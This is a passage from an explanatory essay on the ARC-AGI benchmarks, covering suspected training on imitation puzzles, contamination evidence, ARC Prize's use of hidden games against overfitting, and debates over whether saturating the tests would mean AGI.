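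This explanation predicts that models will do badly on each new kind of puzzle and catch up once developers train them on it. Scores on every version of the ARC-AGI tests started very low, which fits that prediction. But Sol's gain from better memory required no new training, so a lack of practice can't explain that part of its low score.

### The objection that developers train on similar tasks

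If models do badly because they lack practice, developers can improve their scores by training them on similar tasks. A reader of Romero's essay objected that developers beat every benchmark this way, by building large collections of similar games to prepare the model. The reader thought this defeated the purpose, because intelligence means dealing with something completely new.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train a model for the test. The model generates new puzzles in the test's format and solves them, and a program checks the answers. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden test puzzle will resemble one the model was trained on.

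ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

The model had evidently seen ARC-AGI material. That alone doesn't prove that anyone trained it on millions of imitation tasks, because the first ARC-AGI tasks have been public since 2019 and many websites discuss them.

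Scores across the three tests also give the objection some support. In November, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Training aimed at the older puzzles could explain the gap, but so could the extra exploring and remembering that the ARC-AGI-3 games require.

For ARC-AGI-3, commentators mainly suspect that models built after the format became public were prepared for it. The Decoder suggests how Anthropic could have done this with Opus 5 without seeing the hidden games. Annotators could have marked useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, and further training could have rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself. Anthropic has not explained the gain, so this remains a possibility. The best outside evidence for it is that Opus 5 improved much less on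 Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3.

There is less reason to suspect that OpenAI trained Sol on games imitating those in ARC-AGI-3. If OpenAI had trained the whole GPT-5.6 family this way, the smaller models, Terra and Luna, would probably have scored more than 1%. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI could have trained only Sol on such games, or the smaller models could have failed for other reasons.

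Ning thinks such training could become broader. He compares ARC-AGI-3 with coding, where models first mastered HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, then moved on to competitions with new problems, and now work as coding agents. As researchers add stranger puzzles, models could learn to solve a wider range of abstract problems. If he is right, training on tasks similar to a benchmark's makes the score misleading at first but can eventually produce the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

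### ARC Prize's defence of hidden games

ARC Prize made a larger share of ARC-AGI-3 private because of what had happened to its earlier tests. *ARC-AGI-3* says ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas the new test has more than four private games for every public one. Imitating the public games is also poor preparation for the private ones, which mostly work differently.

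The foundation worries about two kinds of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. The first is task-specific overfitting, where a developer prepares a system for particular games it has seen. Keeping games secret is a very good defence against that. It helps much less against domain-specific overfitting, where a developer prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many imitations, because the hidden games still share the grid, the controls and the progression of levels.

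ARC Prize says its official leaderboard will discount gains from direct targeting "to the extent possible". It may not be able to discount much, since outsiders can't normally inspect a company's training data. The foundation compares a suitable model to a person who walks into its testing centre with no knowledge of ARC-AGI-3. But that person may have played video games for years, so some general preparation is fair. It is hard to say how much, and RHAE doesn't make the correction for priors that Chollet's definition requires.

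### Does saturation mean AGI?

Romero wrote that there is no artificial general intelligence (AGI) "until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated," and that it may not arrive even then. Whether he is right depends on how AGI is defined.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a model that can't learn games ordinary people can learn isn't an AGI, but learning them wouldn't show that a model is one, because the games cover only a small range of human skills. The reader who objected to training on similar tasks compared this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a test can refute a scientific theory but can't prove it.

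The refutation holds only if the model failed because of its own limitations. Sol's 7.78% doesn't fit this condition well, because the harness caused part of the failure. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness anyway.

Another popular definition of AGI is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize calls this a useful goal but the wrong way to measure intelligence. Romero suspects that AI companies prefer this definition because businesses pay for software and office work. A model could meet it and still be bad at unfamiliar games, so people who accept the same scores could still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

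Romero's condition is hard to satisfy because "in all its versions" includes tests that nobody has written yet. He asks whether we can speak of AGI while someone can still design a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. That is a reasonable standard, but nobody could be certain that a model had met it, because designers might fail to find such a test for years and then think of one.

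Researchers had a similar argument about o3, which scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) used Chollet's own distinction between skill and intelligence to argue that o3 was not AGI. The question came up again with Astra in September 2026. As Constantin puts it, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result major progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

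The foundation says it made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always work the same way, unlike most of the real world. Its position is consistent, though it may look like changing the standard after the fact, and ARC Prize openly describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, and no set of 135 games could test them all.

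Scores on the next version, ARC-AGI-4, may be harder to interpret. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and will aim it at tasks that require genuinely new ideas. The earlier tests followed the principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", but most people find it hard to come up with such ideas. Unless ordinary people can do the new tasks, a low score on ARC-AGI-4 would be weaker evidence against AGI than a low score on ARC-AGI-3 was.
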